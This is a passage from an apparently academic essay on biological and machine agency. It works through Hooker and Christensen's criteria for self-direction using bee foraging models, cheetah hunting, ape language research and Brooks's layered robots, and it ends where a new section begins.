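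Babcock and McShea call a thing goal-directed if it tends to return to its path after a disturbance and can find that path from many starting points. A rock falling down a well just about qualifies, with gravity as the field that guides it. Agency also depends on how much of the guidance comes from within. A swimmer caught in a rip current and a swimmer escaping from noisy children both move away from the shore, but only the second is controlled by her own wants. More levels of internal control generally mean more agency. Even a nonliving thing like a hurricane has a little, because its rotation as a whole shapes its eye.

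Babcock and McShea's view implies that a bacterium wandering aimlessly where there is no food gradient has *more* agency than one climbing a gradient towards food, because nothing outside it constrains its direction. Interactivists would find this strange, but Babcock and McShea accept it. They think organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings, and they separate having agency from doing well.

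Babcock and McShea's account is a useful corrective for anyone who looks for the whole explanation of a behaviour inside the animal. But the light gives a beetle only its heading. The same sky could guide a beetle back to the pile, so the sky can't explain why going in circles counts as a failure. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that predicting whether a thing will follow a field also requires knowing its internal mechanisms. A search for the system's standards has to begin with those mechanisms, and the theory is not designed to identify which of their effects are standards.

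DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency* (2024), argue against treating organisms as agents in biology. They find no evidence that doing so could advance experimental research. They think complex feedback mechanisms, which operate at several scales and evolved through natural selection, better explain the same phenomena.

One reply, based on Fulda's argument, is that a mechanism explains how a bacterium reached the glucose but not why it would have got there by another route if the first had failed. This reply underestimates mechanisms, because a full description of a feedback loop also covers what would happen under disturbances that never occurred. For example, you can work out from a thermostat's wiring diagram what it would do on a colder day. DiFrisco and Gawne can also point out that psychologists devised outcome devaluation, one of the best tests of evaluation in animals, without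 using theories of self-maintenance.

But their criticism is about what the concept of agency contributes to research, and someone who accepts it can still ask which systems direct themselves. The bacterium's fixed method of steering and the rat's ability to stop working for food that made it ill are both evolved feedback mechanisms, so describing them that way doesn't distinguish them. The distinction between them could be sound even if "agency" turned out to be a poor name for it.

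### Two readings of the requirement

When judging a particular system, one can read the requirement that its standards be "its own" in two ways. The labels below do not come from the literature.

On the **strict reading**, which is closest to Hooker's view, a standard belongs to a system only if it arises from the system's work of keeping itself in existence. To apply this reading, one finds out what keeps the system going and how much of that work the system does, then traces how the standard is connected to that work. For example, one can check whether repeated failure to meet the standard leaves the system less able to sustain itself.

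The **functional reading** accepts any standard that operates inside the system. The only test is whether outcomes affect an internal signal and that signal affects behaviour. The standard can come from metabolism, upbringing or a designer. An observer's private score fails on this reading as well.

| Standard | Strict reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| A bumblebee's measure of good nectar | Counts | Counts |
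| A salmon's spawning ground | Counts only as part of the species' survival | Counts |
| A hunger striker's cause | Counts only through its origin | Counts |
| A firm's cash balance | Counts if the firm maintains itself | Counts if it changes what the firm does |
| A thermostat's set temperature | Doesn't count | Counts |

The last row shows how easily a system can satisfy the functional reading. A thermostat that satisfies it isn't thereby self-directed, but the other criteria have to rule it out. The strict reading excludes thermostats immediately, but it gives awkward results for salmon and martyrs. For most animals most of the time, the two readings agree and there is no need to choose between them. They give different results for machines, whose upkeep is usually someone else's job, so a claim that a machine does or doesn't evaluate its own actions is incomplete unless it specifies which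 reading it relies on.

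## How to judge whether a system changes its own way of acting

Hooker's third capacity is modifying an interaction in light of anticipation and evaluation. In 2000, Christensen and Hooker wrote that self-directed systems *directively* modify how an interaction goes. The adverb matters because almost everything changes over time, whether or not it is self-directed.

Hooker's wording leaves some doubt about how lasting the change must be. A cheetah that swerves when a gazelle swerves has modified an interaction, but so has a guided missile that follows a turning aircraft, even though the missile's method of homing stays the same. Hooker counts the bumblebee as self-directed because it *learns* which flowers are best, so he seems to mean a change that makes a system act differently the next time it meets the same situation.

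### Changes that don't count

Suppose a bumblebee visits mostly blue flowers on Monday and mostly yellow ones on Tuesday. The change meets the criterion only if she switched because the blue flowers had stopped giving her nectar. It doesn't count if her nervous system matured in a way that makes yellow more attractive, if her wings became too worn to reach the higher-growing blue flowers, if she switched by chance, or if someone moved her nest to a field with more yellow flowers. In these cases, the results of her visits played no part in the change.

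An experimenter can separate these explanations by emptying the blue flowers for half the bees and the yellow flowers for the other half. Maturing and wear should affect both groups in the same way, and chance shouldn't move either group consistently towards one colour. If each group moves away from the colour that is empty for it, the results of the visits probably caused the change. To rule out hunger, the experimenter can give each bee a partner that receives the same amount of nectar at the same times, regardless of which colour the partner visits. If a bee abandons blue and its partner doesn't, hunger can't explain the change.

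The change doesn't have to be an improvement. A bee that abandons a good kind of flower after a run of bad luck has still acted on her own evaluation.

Some changes in behaviour follow good or bad events without correcting anything the system did. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025), describe bees that responded more cautiously to ambiguous signals after a simulated predator attack, and more positively after an unexpected reward. Something like a mood could explain both results. A bee in that state has registered that something good or bad happened, but she need not have connected it with her own actions.

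Sometimes only part of an animal changes how it responds. Many animals that can't escape repeated unpleasant stimuli later stop trying, even when escape becomes possible. Chittka and colleagues note that researchers have produced this "learned helplessness" in rats with severed spines and in decapitated cockroaches. A headless cockroach can't weigh up its situation as a whole, yet experience has changed how it responds. Hooker insists that the whole agent anticipates and acts, so he would presumably not accept this as self-direction. A lasting effect of experience is therefore not enough to show that a system has the third capacity.

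### How a bee learns what a flower is worth

In a standard experiment on how bees learn from rewards, a honeybee in a harness smells an odour and then receives sugar water on its antennae and tongue. Afterwards the odour alone often makes the bee stick out its tongue. The memory can last for hours after one pairing and for days after three.

In *An identified neuron mediates the unconditioned stimulus in associative olfactory learning*, Hammer (1993) traced the effect of the sugar to a single nerve cell, VUMmx1. The cell branches into three regions on each side of the brain, where it meets the smell pathway. When the cell became active just after an odour, the bee learned the odour as if sugar had followed.

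The finding makes it harder to say what counts as outside modification. An experimenter who empties a flower changes only the bee's surroundings, and the bee's own learning then changes how she responds. An experimenter who rewired her brain would be modifying her from outside. Stimulating VUMmx1 falls between the two, because the experimenter supplies a false signal of sugar but the bee's own mechanism still turns that signal into a new response. This is probably best described as self-modification based on a false evaluation. It also suggests that a change should be judged by the process that makes it, not by who triggered it.

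Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, built a model of foraging on the anatomy and physiology of bees. It starts from an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. The model replaces the activity of the receiving cell with an error signal, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that the bee predicted. In simplified form:

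change in connection = *α* × *x* × (*r* − *V*)

Here *x* is 1 when the bee visits a flower of a certain colour and 0 otherwise, *r* is the reward, *V* is the predicted reward, and *α* is the learning rate, which sets how much one surprise can change the prediction. If the reward matches the prediction, the prediction stays the same. The researchers reported that their model captured strategies that bees and several other animals use when food is uncertain. In 1995 they and a fourth colleague published a version in which a simulated bee flies in a three-dimensional arena of blue and yellow flowers.

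Christensen and Hooker relied on the model rather than on Hammer's experiment. *Self-directed Agents* cites the 1995 version of the model and *The Predictive Brain* (Montague and Sejnowski, 1994), a review of how the timing of nerve signals affects learning, but it does not cite Hammer. Hooker later wrote in an endnote that "coincidence-prediction" circuits underlie self-directedness in bumblebees. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the cell Hammer identified belongs to a honeybee, and a model can reproduce a bumblebee's choices without the bumblebee's brain working the same way.

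### Seven empty flowers

If only one colour is in view at a time, the model's rule reduces to a single line. With a learning rate of 0.2, it is:

*V* ← *V* + 0.2(*r* − *V*)

The arrow means that the result on the right becomes the new value of *V*. Suppose a bee values blue flowers at 2 and yellow ones at 0.5, and always visits the colour with the higher value. Then the blue flowers stop producing nectar, so *r* is 0. After one empty visit, blue falls to 2 + 0.2(0 − 2) = 1.6. Each further visit removes another fifth of what is left:

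| Empty visits to blue | Value of blue | Value of yellow | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Yellow |

After the seventh empty visit, blue's value to the bee falls below yellow's, and she switches to yellow. She now responds differently to the same two colours because of the results of her own visits.

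This formula contains all three of Hooker's capacities in a very simple form. *V* is what the bee anticipates, *r* is how she evaluates the result, and the update uses both to modify her later choices. That is probably why the bumblebee appealed to Christensen and Hooker as an example.

As with a rat's lever pressing, this could still be a habit, and *V* could be just the strength of the bee's attraction to a colour. But some indirect evidence suggests that bees form expectations. Experiments have found that bees often judge a reward against what they have recently received, so the same nectar can be good or disappointing, which a simple attraction to a colour would not explain.

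### What the update rule leaves fixed

The rule revises the values of flowers but can't revise any part of itself, including the learning rate, which strongly affects how soon the bee switches. At a rate of 0.5, she would leave blue after three empty visits, and at 0.05 she would need 28. Which rate is better depends on the meadow. Suppose each blue flower has an even chance of holding 4 units of nectar or none, so that blue is still worth 2 on average. A bee with a rate of 0.5 will abandon blue if her next three flowers are all empty, which happens one time in 8. With a rate of 0.2, she would need seven empty flowers in a row, which happens one time in 128. But if the blue flowers have no nectar left, the faster learner wastes fewer visits. A bee that used only this rule could not find out which kind of meadow she was in and adjust her learning rate to suit it.

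The rule also cannot change what counts as a reward, because it takes *r* as given. In real bumblebees, the reward signal seems to combine several qualities. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2024) reported that both the sugar concentration and the viscosity of nectar shape the insects' preferences. If a nectar with the right sweetness and thickness contained a slow poison, the rule would keep raising the value of the flower that produced it.

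The third fixed element is the set of features the bee attends to. Suppose she keeps one value for each colour, and the flowers near a hedge are empty while the rest are full. Each empty blue flower by the hedge lowers her estimate of blue flowers everywhere. She has learned from the failure but blamed colour instead of location, and more visits won't help unless something leads her to take location into account.

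Finally, the update doesn't determine how often the bee explores. If she always chooses the colour with the higher estimated value, she won't notice when yellow flowers improve from 0.5 to 3, because she changes her estimate of yellow only by visiting it. To notice the change, she would have to visit some flowers that look like a bad choice. Real foragers collect food and information at the same time, and whenever they visit a familiar flower, they miss a chance to learn about another.

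Natural selection can adjust all four of these elements over generations, but that change would come from outside the bee. To adjust them within her lifetime, she would need some further way of learning about her own learning.

### Is Hooker right about what bumblebees can't do?

Hooker says that bumblebees can't learn to anticipate flowering patterns by species, season or location, can't modify or extend their norms, and can't modify their learning strategy. The basic update rule has exactly these limits, but real bees may be less limited.

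**Flowering patterns.** Biologists have known since the 1920s that honeybees can learn what time of day a feeder will offer sugar. Many flowers produce most of their nectar at certain hours, so this comes close to anticipating a flowering pattern. One can reproduce it by giving each flower separate morning and afternoon values. It doesn't follow that bumblebees can do the same, or that either species anticipates the seasons. Hooker's claim is safe for seasons, but more because of a worker bee's lifespan than her intelligence. She forages for only a few weeks, so she can't learn from one spring what to expect in the next.

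Chittka and colleagues describe an experiment in which bumblebees foraged on yellow artificial flowers, some with plastic model crab spiders on them. If a bee landed on a flower with a spider, sponge-covered pincers trapped her briefly. In later tests, the bees hesitated and scanned the flowers before deciding whether to land. They usually rejected flowers with a model spider and rejected safe flowers more often than before.

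A bumblebee that learns from an attack not to land without looking seems to have acquired a norm much like the young cheetah's about breaking cover. Hooker could reply that scanning is an inborn reaction to danger, and that the attack merely switched it on. One could test this by checking whether bees scan only the kinds of flower where they were attacked, and whether they stop after enough safe landings. If they do both, the scanning depends on what they have learned about landing and is not just general alarm.

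Another experiment probably doesn't reveal a new norm. Bumblebees repeatedly returned to an area where they could roll small coloured balls, although they received no sugar for it. Chittka and colleagues conclude that the activity itself seems rewarding. If so, bees value more than food, but they may be born with this preference. Young bees rolled balls more often than older ones, which would be unexpected if bees developed the preference through experience.

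**Learning strategy.** Honeybees provide the best evidence against Hooker here. They failed to learn the difference between two camouflaged shapes even after extensive training. After practising on the same shapes without camouflage, they could tell the camouflaged ones apart with high accuracy. Experience had apparently taught them what to look for, which is something the simple update can't change. However, the experimenters chose the order of the tasks. A bee would be revising her learning strategy in a much stronger sense if she noticed she was failing and looked for an easier case to practise on, and nothing in this experiment suggests that bees do so.

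Bumblebees can also learn to pull a string to get at an artificial flower. This is a new way of reaching food, not just a new preference among flowers, so it fits the third capacity well whether or not the bees understand how pulling works. How much anticipation it involves is less clear. Wen, Lu and colleagues, also from the Chittka Lab, asked in 2024 whether bees that prefer continuous strings to interrupted ones understand how pulling brings the flower closer. The preference alone isn't enough to establish this, because a bee might choose whatever looks most like the string that worked before.

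Learning from other bees raises a different difficulty, since one bee's success can change another's behaviour. Copying alone would not meet Hooker's criterion, because the copier hasn't evaluated anything. But if she tries a flower that others visit and returns only when it gives *her* nectar, she gets the variation from copying and uses her own evaluation to choose what to keep.

Hooker therefore underestimated bees in at least one respect, since they can learn which features to look for. The evidence against his broader claim, that bees don't revise how they learn, is weaker. In most of these experiments, a training schedule set by someone else led the bees to change, and the results don't settle whether a bee can detect a fault in her own method of learning.

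### Why complex movement might require higher-order control

A simple rule is enough for the bumblebee partly because her task is simple. Christensen hypothesized in 2004 that more complex sensing and movement create pressure for higher-order control. The hypothesis also covers learning about the context of an action.

A calculation, which is not Christensen's, illustrates the hypothesis. A bee that distinguishes four colours needs to learn four values, one for each. If a flower's value also depends on three times of day and five places, she needs 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. At seven visits for each value, revising them all would take 420 visits. The numbers grow much faster with movement. A limb with three joints that can each take ten positions has 1,000 postures, and two such limbs have a million combinations. An animal can't learn the value of each combination separately, so it has to find out which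 differences matter and ignore the rest. An animal with more complicated movements therefore has more to gain from a process that does this.

Christensen finds integration in both motor adaptation and conceptual learning, which supports continuity between the two but doesn't show that complicated movement caused conceptual learning to evolve.

Comparisons between animal groups address the evolutionary claim more directly. Coombs and Trestman, in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, examined 35 traits in 17 animal lineages. They found complex brains and cognition linked to active vision and visually guided skills in only three: vertebrates, arthropods, and the molluscs that include octopuses. They think these traits allowed animals to move from mostly reactive to more proactive behaviour. This is roughly the pattern that Christensen's hypothesis predicts.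 But three lineages are few, and something else they share, such as hunting and being hunted, might have favoured both skilled movement and complex brains. Hooker claimed only initial empirical support for the theory's account of how cognition evolved, and expected more detailed studies of brains and body plans to show how far it holds.

Christensen's other 2004 paper, *Self-directedness*, raises a problem for saying which part of a system has changed. Christensen criticizes the usual picture of cognition as a set of representations and rules. He argues that such models are inflexible and soon demand too much computation, and that real animals cope with complexity because their cognitive and non-cognitive processes are closely coupled. If he is right, a bee may have no separate learning rate or list of features to revise. The Chittka Lab's work on social learning offers a small example. Lu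 and colleagues (2024) reported that what bumblebees learn from one another depends on how they face the flowers, so a change in how a bee moves can also change what she learns.

### Finding out which part has changed

The parts of the update rule are still useful for designing tests, even if no part of the brain corresponds neatly to any of them. The following observations, which adapt the bee experiments to Hooker's criterion, would point to different kinds of change:

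| What may have changed | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The value of an option | The animal avoids the option that failed, and its other preferences stay the same |
| The learning rate | After living in a changeable environment, it needs fewer failures before it switches |
| What counts as a reward | It starts to work for a result that previously had no effect on it, though it is no hungrier than before |
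| The features it attends to | It learns a new distinction faster if the distinction depends on a feature that mattered earlier |
| How much it explores | It tries poor options more often, though its estimates of them have not changed |
| The method itself | It performs a new action or sequence, such as scanning before landing |
| Only its temporary state | The old behaviour returns when hunger, tiredness or alarm passes |
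| Its body | The change also appears in animals of the same age and condition that never experienced the outcomes |

Different changes can produce the same behaviour, so one observation is rarely enough. Suppose a bee that used to leave blue flowers after seven empty visits now leaves after three. Her learning rate may have risen from 0.2 to 0.5. But if she had started the day valuing blue at 0.9 instead of 2, she would also have left after three visits at the old rate, since her estimates would have fallen to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46. An experimenter can tell the two apart by refilling the flowers. A higher learning rate should also make her raise her estimate of blue faster than before, while a lower starting estimate should not.

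## Learning how to learn while learning a task

When blue flowers run out of nectar, a bumblebee learns to prefer yellow ones, but her way of learning stays much the same. Christensen identified a more demanding kind of learning in which the way of learning improves too, and called it self-directed anticipative learning, or SDAL. By attempting a task, the learner gets better at it and also at telling what it requires and how to learn it. According to Hooker, cheetah cubs learn this way but bumblebees don't. He still counts the bumblebee as self-directed, so SDAL is a stronger form of self-direction, not a fourth capacity that every self-directed system needs. He relies on SDAL to explain intelligence.

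### Open problems

Hooker calls a problem open if nobody has specified its goal, categories and methods when work on it begins. "How do I throw a good party?" is an open problem, whereas "What is 1 + 1?" comes with everything needed to answer it. Someone who has never given a party doesn't know what would make it good, whether the music matters more than the guest list, or how to find out beforehand. Hooker's other examples include winning at tennis, becoming a mature adult and having a stable democracy.

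Hooker thinks that the basic problems of life are all open. An animal starts out ignorant of its surroundings, of what its own body needs and of what that body can do. Solving a well-defined problem is, for him, a secondary skill, because applying rules is trivial compared with inventing useful ones and showing that they suit the task. The real power of intelligence lies in turning a vague problem into a better defined one. (He added in 2009 that artificial intelligence had made no significant progress on open problems, but he was writing about formal rule systems, long before today's language models.)

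He also argues that no simple rule-following procedure could do this. A learner can fill the gaps in its knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, and it learns nothing if it could have foreseen the result. He concludes that procedures such as inference from clear data can't capture what interaction contributes.

The argument's last step does not follow, because the bee's update rule is a fixed formula and still lets her learn from rewards she couldn't foresee. The argument does support the weaker claim that a procedure fails when success depends on something its categories leave out. A bee that judges flowers only by colour, for example, will fail if the reward depends on their location.

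In describing his KLI project, Christensen defines open problems roughly as those in which the agent at first can't recognise or act on the factors that will eventually bring success. It solves the problem by gradually changing what it can represent and do. The goal may be clear from the start. A hungry cub, for example, already wants a meal but doesn't know that its distance from the prey matters.

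### What a cub learns from a failed hunt

Christensen and Hooker argued in 2000 that an animal has to learn when its interactions with its surroundings are too complex for genes to specify effective action in advance. Hooker's cub at first judges its hunting by whether it is still hungry, and has at most a vague expectation that chasing prey leads to food. It breaks cover, gives chase and fails, and its hunger lets it detect that it failed but not why.

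Some invented figures show what the cub has to discover. If a cheetah runs at 25 metres a second and its prey at 20, and the cheetah can keep this up for 12 seconds, then:

greatest useful starting distance = (25 − 20) × 12 = 60 metres

A cub that starts its chase 100 metres from its prey will still be 40 metres behind when it has to stop. Once it connects such failures with breaking cover too soon, its expectation, its standard and its method all change. It expects a distant chase to fail, it can judge a stalk by how close it has got before any chase begins, and it creeps closer.

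The new standard also makes the remaining faults easier to find. Suppose the cub hunts 100 times. In 80 hunts it starts from too far away, and all of them fail. In the other 20 it starts close enough, but 10 fail because the prey dodges. Only 10 of the 90 failures come from dodging, so the cub learns little about that problem from a typical failed hunt. Once it always starts close enough, half its hunts still fail, but every failure comes from dodging. Hooker describes this as a virtuous circle, in which a better hunter is also better at recognising the errors in its hunting.

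A detective uses a profile of the murderer to search for clues, and revises the profile as clues turn up. At first the detective suspects a lover and maps the victim's personal relationships. Then a receipt points to business creditors, so the detective revises the profile and turns to financial analysis, which changes what counts as a clue. A bank statement that seemed irrelevant on the first day may now be the most important item in the file.

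In *Re-modelling scientific change*, Hooker (2018) lists five things such a learner can revise: the problem, the description of what would solve it, the methods, the data about constraints, and the partial solutions. He imagines someone designing a bank branch for a square plot. Standard layouts don't fit, so the designer stops trying to adapt one and looks for any layout that avoids congestion and keeps every service accessible. When that fails too, the designer drops the unstated assumption that a branch must be on one floor at street level. A bank on several floors requires new data on how customers move about, new methods for planning their routes, and a new standard, such as the shortest average path.

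To learn from this, the designer has to remember which combinations of problem, standard and method came up and how well each worked. Hooker calls the result double learning because the designer learns both about this branch and about designing branches in general.

### Ape language research as a test case

Hooker's most developed example is the attempt to teach language to apes. On his account, the early researchers had only a poorly defined idea of what they were looking for. Teachers trained apes to use symbols that people had chosen, and the researchers took success at this as a sign of linguistic ability.

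The psychologist Herbert Terrace became the best-known critic of the ape-language studies after running one himself, Project Nim. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language and Only Humans Can*, Terrace (2019) recalls discovering that the chimpanzee's signing was an artefact of its teachers' prompts. Hooker divides Terrace's criticism into two parts. The first is that ordinary conditioning could explain what the apes did, especially if experimenters unintentionally cued them. The second is that even without such cues, the apes' performance might not meet the requirements for a language.

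Support then grew for abandoning the research. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh belonged to a minority who instead reconsidered what they were studying. She treated language as a means of influencing what others do, and arranged for apes to communicate with each other about things that mattered to them. In one task, a chimpanzee could reach some food only by using a symbol to ask another chimpanzee for the right tool. Shanker and King, in *The Emergence of a New Paradigm in Ape Language Research*, quote her later view that comprehension begins in routines between individuals, which she compares to a dance whose partners negotiate the score as they go. (Shanker has also written with Savage-Rumbaugh, so his opinion that this was a new paradigm isn't fully independent.)

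These changes depended on one another, much as SDAL requires. Savage-Rumbaugh thought of language as social, so she had a reason to let apes communicate with each other. This removed human teachers from the exchange, which made stricter tests possible. Tightening the old tests alone would have dealt with unintended cues but given the apes no more reason to use symbols. Hooker reports that the apes' performance improved, even by the stricter standards.

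*Insights From Language-Trained Apes*, a recent review, links rearing in socially and linguistically rich surroundings to abilities that resemble parts of early language learning in humans. This gives some further support to her view that social life is important to how apes learn, but it doesn't bear on whether researchers reached that view through SDAL.

Hooker also says that the new results undercut the charge that this wasn't language. Terrace disagrees. According to Columbia Magazine, he replied that knowing the words for objects is different from combining words to form new thoughts, which he regards as the hallmark of language. He denies that Savage-Rumbaugh's new standard of success measures the right thing.

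The later history is just as hard to classify. Wayman reports in *A 'talking' ape's death signals the end of an era* that scientists now study how apes communicate in the wild, and that one group has compiled a lexicon of bonobo calls, some of which modify others. *Beyond Speciesism*, a chapter on the earlier research, had already raised the question of whether people should learn the apes' "language" instead. An advocate of SDAL could call this shift another improvement in the definition of the problem. But a 2022 chapter is titled *A Requiem for Ape Language Research*, and a sceptic could say that researchers simply gave up on the original problem.

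The theory's own advocates chose the case. Hooker says in an endnote that Christensen first identified it as an example during their joint research. Hooker and Robert Farrell, Christensen's successor as a postdoctoral researcher, published a detailed analysis in 2007, which Hooker says "fully supports" the model. Hooker's other extended example from science is his own work in plasma physics. At first he didn't know whether a resonance known from idealised theory would appear in a real plasma, or whether his probes could detect it. By the end he had a specially designed vessel and a procedure that relied on varying the magnetic field. Both histories may be accurate, but examples that advocates pick because they fit the theory can't show how often scientists learn this way.

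### Does blind variation do the same job?

A rival tradition explains learning without SDAL. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, it treats trial-and-error learning and the development of scientific theories as selection processes. The psychologist Donald Campbell was its leading American advocate. A memorial issue of *Evolution and Cognition* (1997) summarises his view that every improvement in the fit between a system and its environment comes from variation and selective retention. The variation is blind because nothing guarantees beforehand that a variant will work. Reward and punishment substitute for natural selection by selecting behaviour long before the organism would survive or die because of it.

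Hooker agrees that all creative adaptation involves variation, selection and retention. He differs from Campbell over how much the learner regulates them. Scientists, for instance, rarely test proposals that contradict well-established principles, which limits variation. They design experiments so that only certain signals count, which shapes selection, and they pass successful methods on through journals and textbooks to the fields that can use them. Hooker claims four advantages for learning that the learner regulates over learning that nothing regulates:

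1. **It accumulates.** The learner keeps what worked and builds on it.
2. **It has a direction.** The learner's broader goals keep new skills relevant, and those skills in turn improve the learning.
3. **It is faster** at reshaping how the learner acts.
4. **It draws organisation from the environment**, which an unregulated process uses only to select among variants.

Organisation can accumulate without regulation, though. Suppose a lock has three dials with ten positions each. Someone who sets all three at random, without remembering past attempts, will need 1,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks and stays put when it reaches the right position, random guessing takes an average of 10 attempts per dial, or 30 in all. The guesses are still blind, but fewer are needed because the lock retains each correct one. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) describes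 variation and selection as a ratchet that occurs throughout nature. Hooker says that natural selection retains its results in the genes of a population, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that unregulated processes accumulate organisation only by accident.

Campbell's theory can also give learning a direction. *Principia Cybernetica* (1995), an online reference work, explains that whatever selects behaviour can itself vary and be selected at a higher level. The cub's standard of nearness would be such a selector, and hunger would select it. In *The Organization of Knowledge* (1999), Christensen and Hooker object that Campbell's approach is "opaque to organization". Calling nearness a stand-in for hunger doesn't explain how it regulates what the cub does. This complaint about missing detail is fair, but one could add the detail without giving up the idea of selection.

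Hooker admits that the greater speed of regulated learning doesn't help if the learning goes in the wrong direction. For example, a detective with the wrong profile may take longer to find the murderer than one who checks the suspects in alphabetical order.

Campbell's claim about the environment marks a clearer difference. Suppose a detective has eight suspects. An alibi for one leaves seven but doesn't help the detective choose whom to check next. A receipt showing that the victim owed money may leave only the two creditors and also give the detective a reason to look at their accounts. The detective has then learned a new way to search, as well as whether an old guess was right. Campbell's theory can accommodate this too, but only by describing how the detective interprets the receipt, which is the kind of organisation Christensen and Hooker want to put at the centre.

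### Can a learner improve without a clear standard?

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something if he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. SDAL faces a version of this problem. Hooker says SDAL can begin without specific criteria of success and refine them along the way, but a learner with no criterion seems unable to tell a refinement from a mistake.

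The cub always has hunger as a criterion of success while it works out what else to aim for. If creeping closer didn't lead to more meals, the cub would have no reason to aim for nearness. This fixed criterion makes the cub's problem less open than Hooker's general definition suggests. The problem fits Christensen's definition better, since the cub can register success but doesn't yet know what brings it.

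A detective has no comparable signal, and her profile of the murderer influences what she notices. If she is convinced that the murderer was a lover, she may interview only lovers, find that several of them behave strangely when the police call, and become more confident. Hooker's description applies if the profile is "at least partially accurate". When it isn't, the same process can entrench the error. To correct it, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the profile, such as an alibi that rules out her favourite suspect whatever his motives.

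In design and science, the standard may change between attempts. Hooker's 2018 model includes a memory of how much value each combination of problem, standard and method produced, so that the learner can follow the trend. But the bank designer first values a layout for avoiding congestion, and later for keeping paths short and bringing customers into contact with other services. Hooker doesn't provide a common scale for comparing these scores, so it is unclear what the trend measures.

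In some cases, researchers can get around this by applying both standards to both attempts. For example, they could take apes trained by the old and new methods and give them all both the original vocabulary tests, with all cues removed, and the newer tests of communication between apes. If the new training led to better results on both, even someone who rejected the new standard would have to admit that something had improved. If it helped only on the newer tests, Terrace could reasonably say that the researchers were now testing for something different.

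### Does the description fit any successful inquiry?

Almost every success looks like SDAL in retrospect, because people usually understand a problem better once they have solved it, and a historian can nearly always find an error that led to a new method. Hooker adds to this worry by describing what happens "when successful" and "if all goes well". In 2018 he wrote that certain insoluble problems, such as those with an impossible deadline, shouldn't count against his model. That is fair for impossible deadlines, but if advocates excused every failure this way and found the cycle in every success, no history could count against SDAL.

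Hooker makes a similar complaint about evolutionary models of science, which he calls uninformative unless they specify the structures that produce variation, selection and retention. SDAL should meet the same demand. A fair test would start with research programmes whose outcome nobody knows yet, state in advance what would count as a revised standard or method, and have people judge the records without knowing which programmes later succeeded. Suppose the cycle appeared in 18 of 20 successful programmes. If it also appeared in 18 of 20 failures, it wouldn't explain success. If it appeared in only 6 of the failures, the model would have some support, although successful programmes might revise more just because they last longer.

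The cub's story is open to a simpler explanation too. An animal that kept a separate value for each starting distance could learn to start close by the bee's simple reward rule. Its later failures would then point to dodging, just as before, without the animal having learned anything about how to learn. Hooker describes how cubs become hunters, but he doesn't report an experiment that rules this out. The following observations, which are not an established test, would help to tell the two apart:

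| What to observe | Repeated simple learning | SDAL |
|---|---|---|
| A new task of the same kind with different details | Takes about as many attempts as the first | Takes fewer attempts |
| A partial result that had no effect at first | Still has no effect | Comes to count as progress or failure and guides later attempts |
| A failure with several possible causes | The learner tries the same thing again or drops it | The learner tries something that will show which cause was responsible |
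| A method that stops producing improvement | The learner continues until someone changes the training | The learner looks for another way to learn |

Faster learning alone doesn't show that a learner has learned how to learn. If it needs 12 attempts on the first task, 7 on the second and 4 on the third, it may have learned how to approach such tasks, or it may just have become calmer or more used to the equipment. A comparison group that spends the same time on unrelated tasks with the same equipment can help rule out the second explanation. If that group still needs about 12 attempts on the third task, familiarity doesn't explain the improvement.

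An experimenter can test whether a learner's own choices matter by pairing it with a second learner that sees the same attempts and results in the same order but doesn't choose them. If the first learner then does better on a new task, choosing its own attempts probably helped.

SDAL also implies that better standards lead to better methods, which an experimenter could test by asking two groups of people to work on the same open problem. One group could revise its idea of success, while the other would have to judge every attempt by the original standard. People who don't know which group produced which result could then score the results by both the original and the revised standards. If the restricted group improved its methods just as quickly, revising the standard contributed nothing, and SDAL would be the wrong explanation of how either group learned.

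## Robots and reinforcement learners judged by the criteria

All the animals judged so far feed and repair themselves, but most machines do neither. Hooker wrote in 2009 that no robot was yet truly autonomous in the biological sense, although roboticists had been calling their machines "autonomous agents" for years. In his view, roboticists relied on a thin, formal notion of autonomy and usually judged a robot by how well it did a single task. He thought they were far from building norm signals into the working of a robot's body, and further still from building a robot that could regenerate itself.

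A robot's lack of internal warning signals and its inability to regenerate are separate shortcomings. An engineer could give a robot a signal for overheating joints that slows it down during any task, but the robot still couldn't grow a new joint. Hooker's definition of self-direction requires self-maintenance, so the inability to regenerate is enough to exclude every robot he had in mind. But a machine that can't regenerate may still anticipate, evaluate or revise how it acts, and one can check each of these abilities before returning to self-maintenance.

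### Brooks's layered robots

Hooker credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks with immediate progress on the open problem of navigating surroundings that keep changing. Brooks thought researchers who tried to build intelligence out of symbols were making the same mistake as someone who studies a Boeing 747's seats, meals and films to find out how it flies, and he started with insects instead.

Rodney Brooks's robots are built in layers, each a small program that connects sensors to motors and does one job. For example, the lowest layer might turn the robot away from nearby objects, the next might make it wander, and the top one might drive it towards open space in the distance. A higher layer can override a lower one's inputs and outputs, but no layer holds a map or a plan. These robots moved through rooms without collisions in less time than older designs took to compute their next move. One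 of them, Herbert, searched an office for soda cans and fetched them.

A robot with only these layers fails all three criteria. It anticipates only in the root sense, because it can detect a wall before reaching it. Nothing in it represents what driving forward will achieve, so if its wheels spin on a rug, no expectation has turned out false. The builder fixed the order of the layers, which looks a little like a set of priorities but stays the same whether things go well or badly for the robot. After a hundred failed attempts to squeeze past a chair, the robot will approach the chair in the same way. An engineer could add a layer that deals with chairs, but that change would come from outside the robot.

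According to Hooker, Brooks recognised that his insect mechanisms wouldn't easily extend to more sophisticated intelligence. Brooks then moved directly from insects to humans, and Hooker worries that he skipped the animals in between, which he should have studied by his own method.

### Robots compared with the interactivist model

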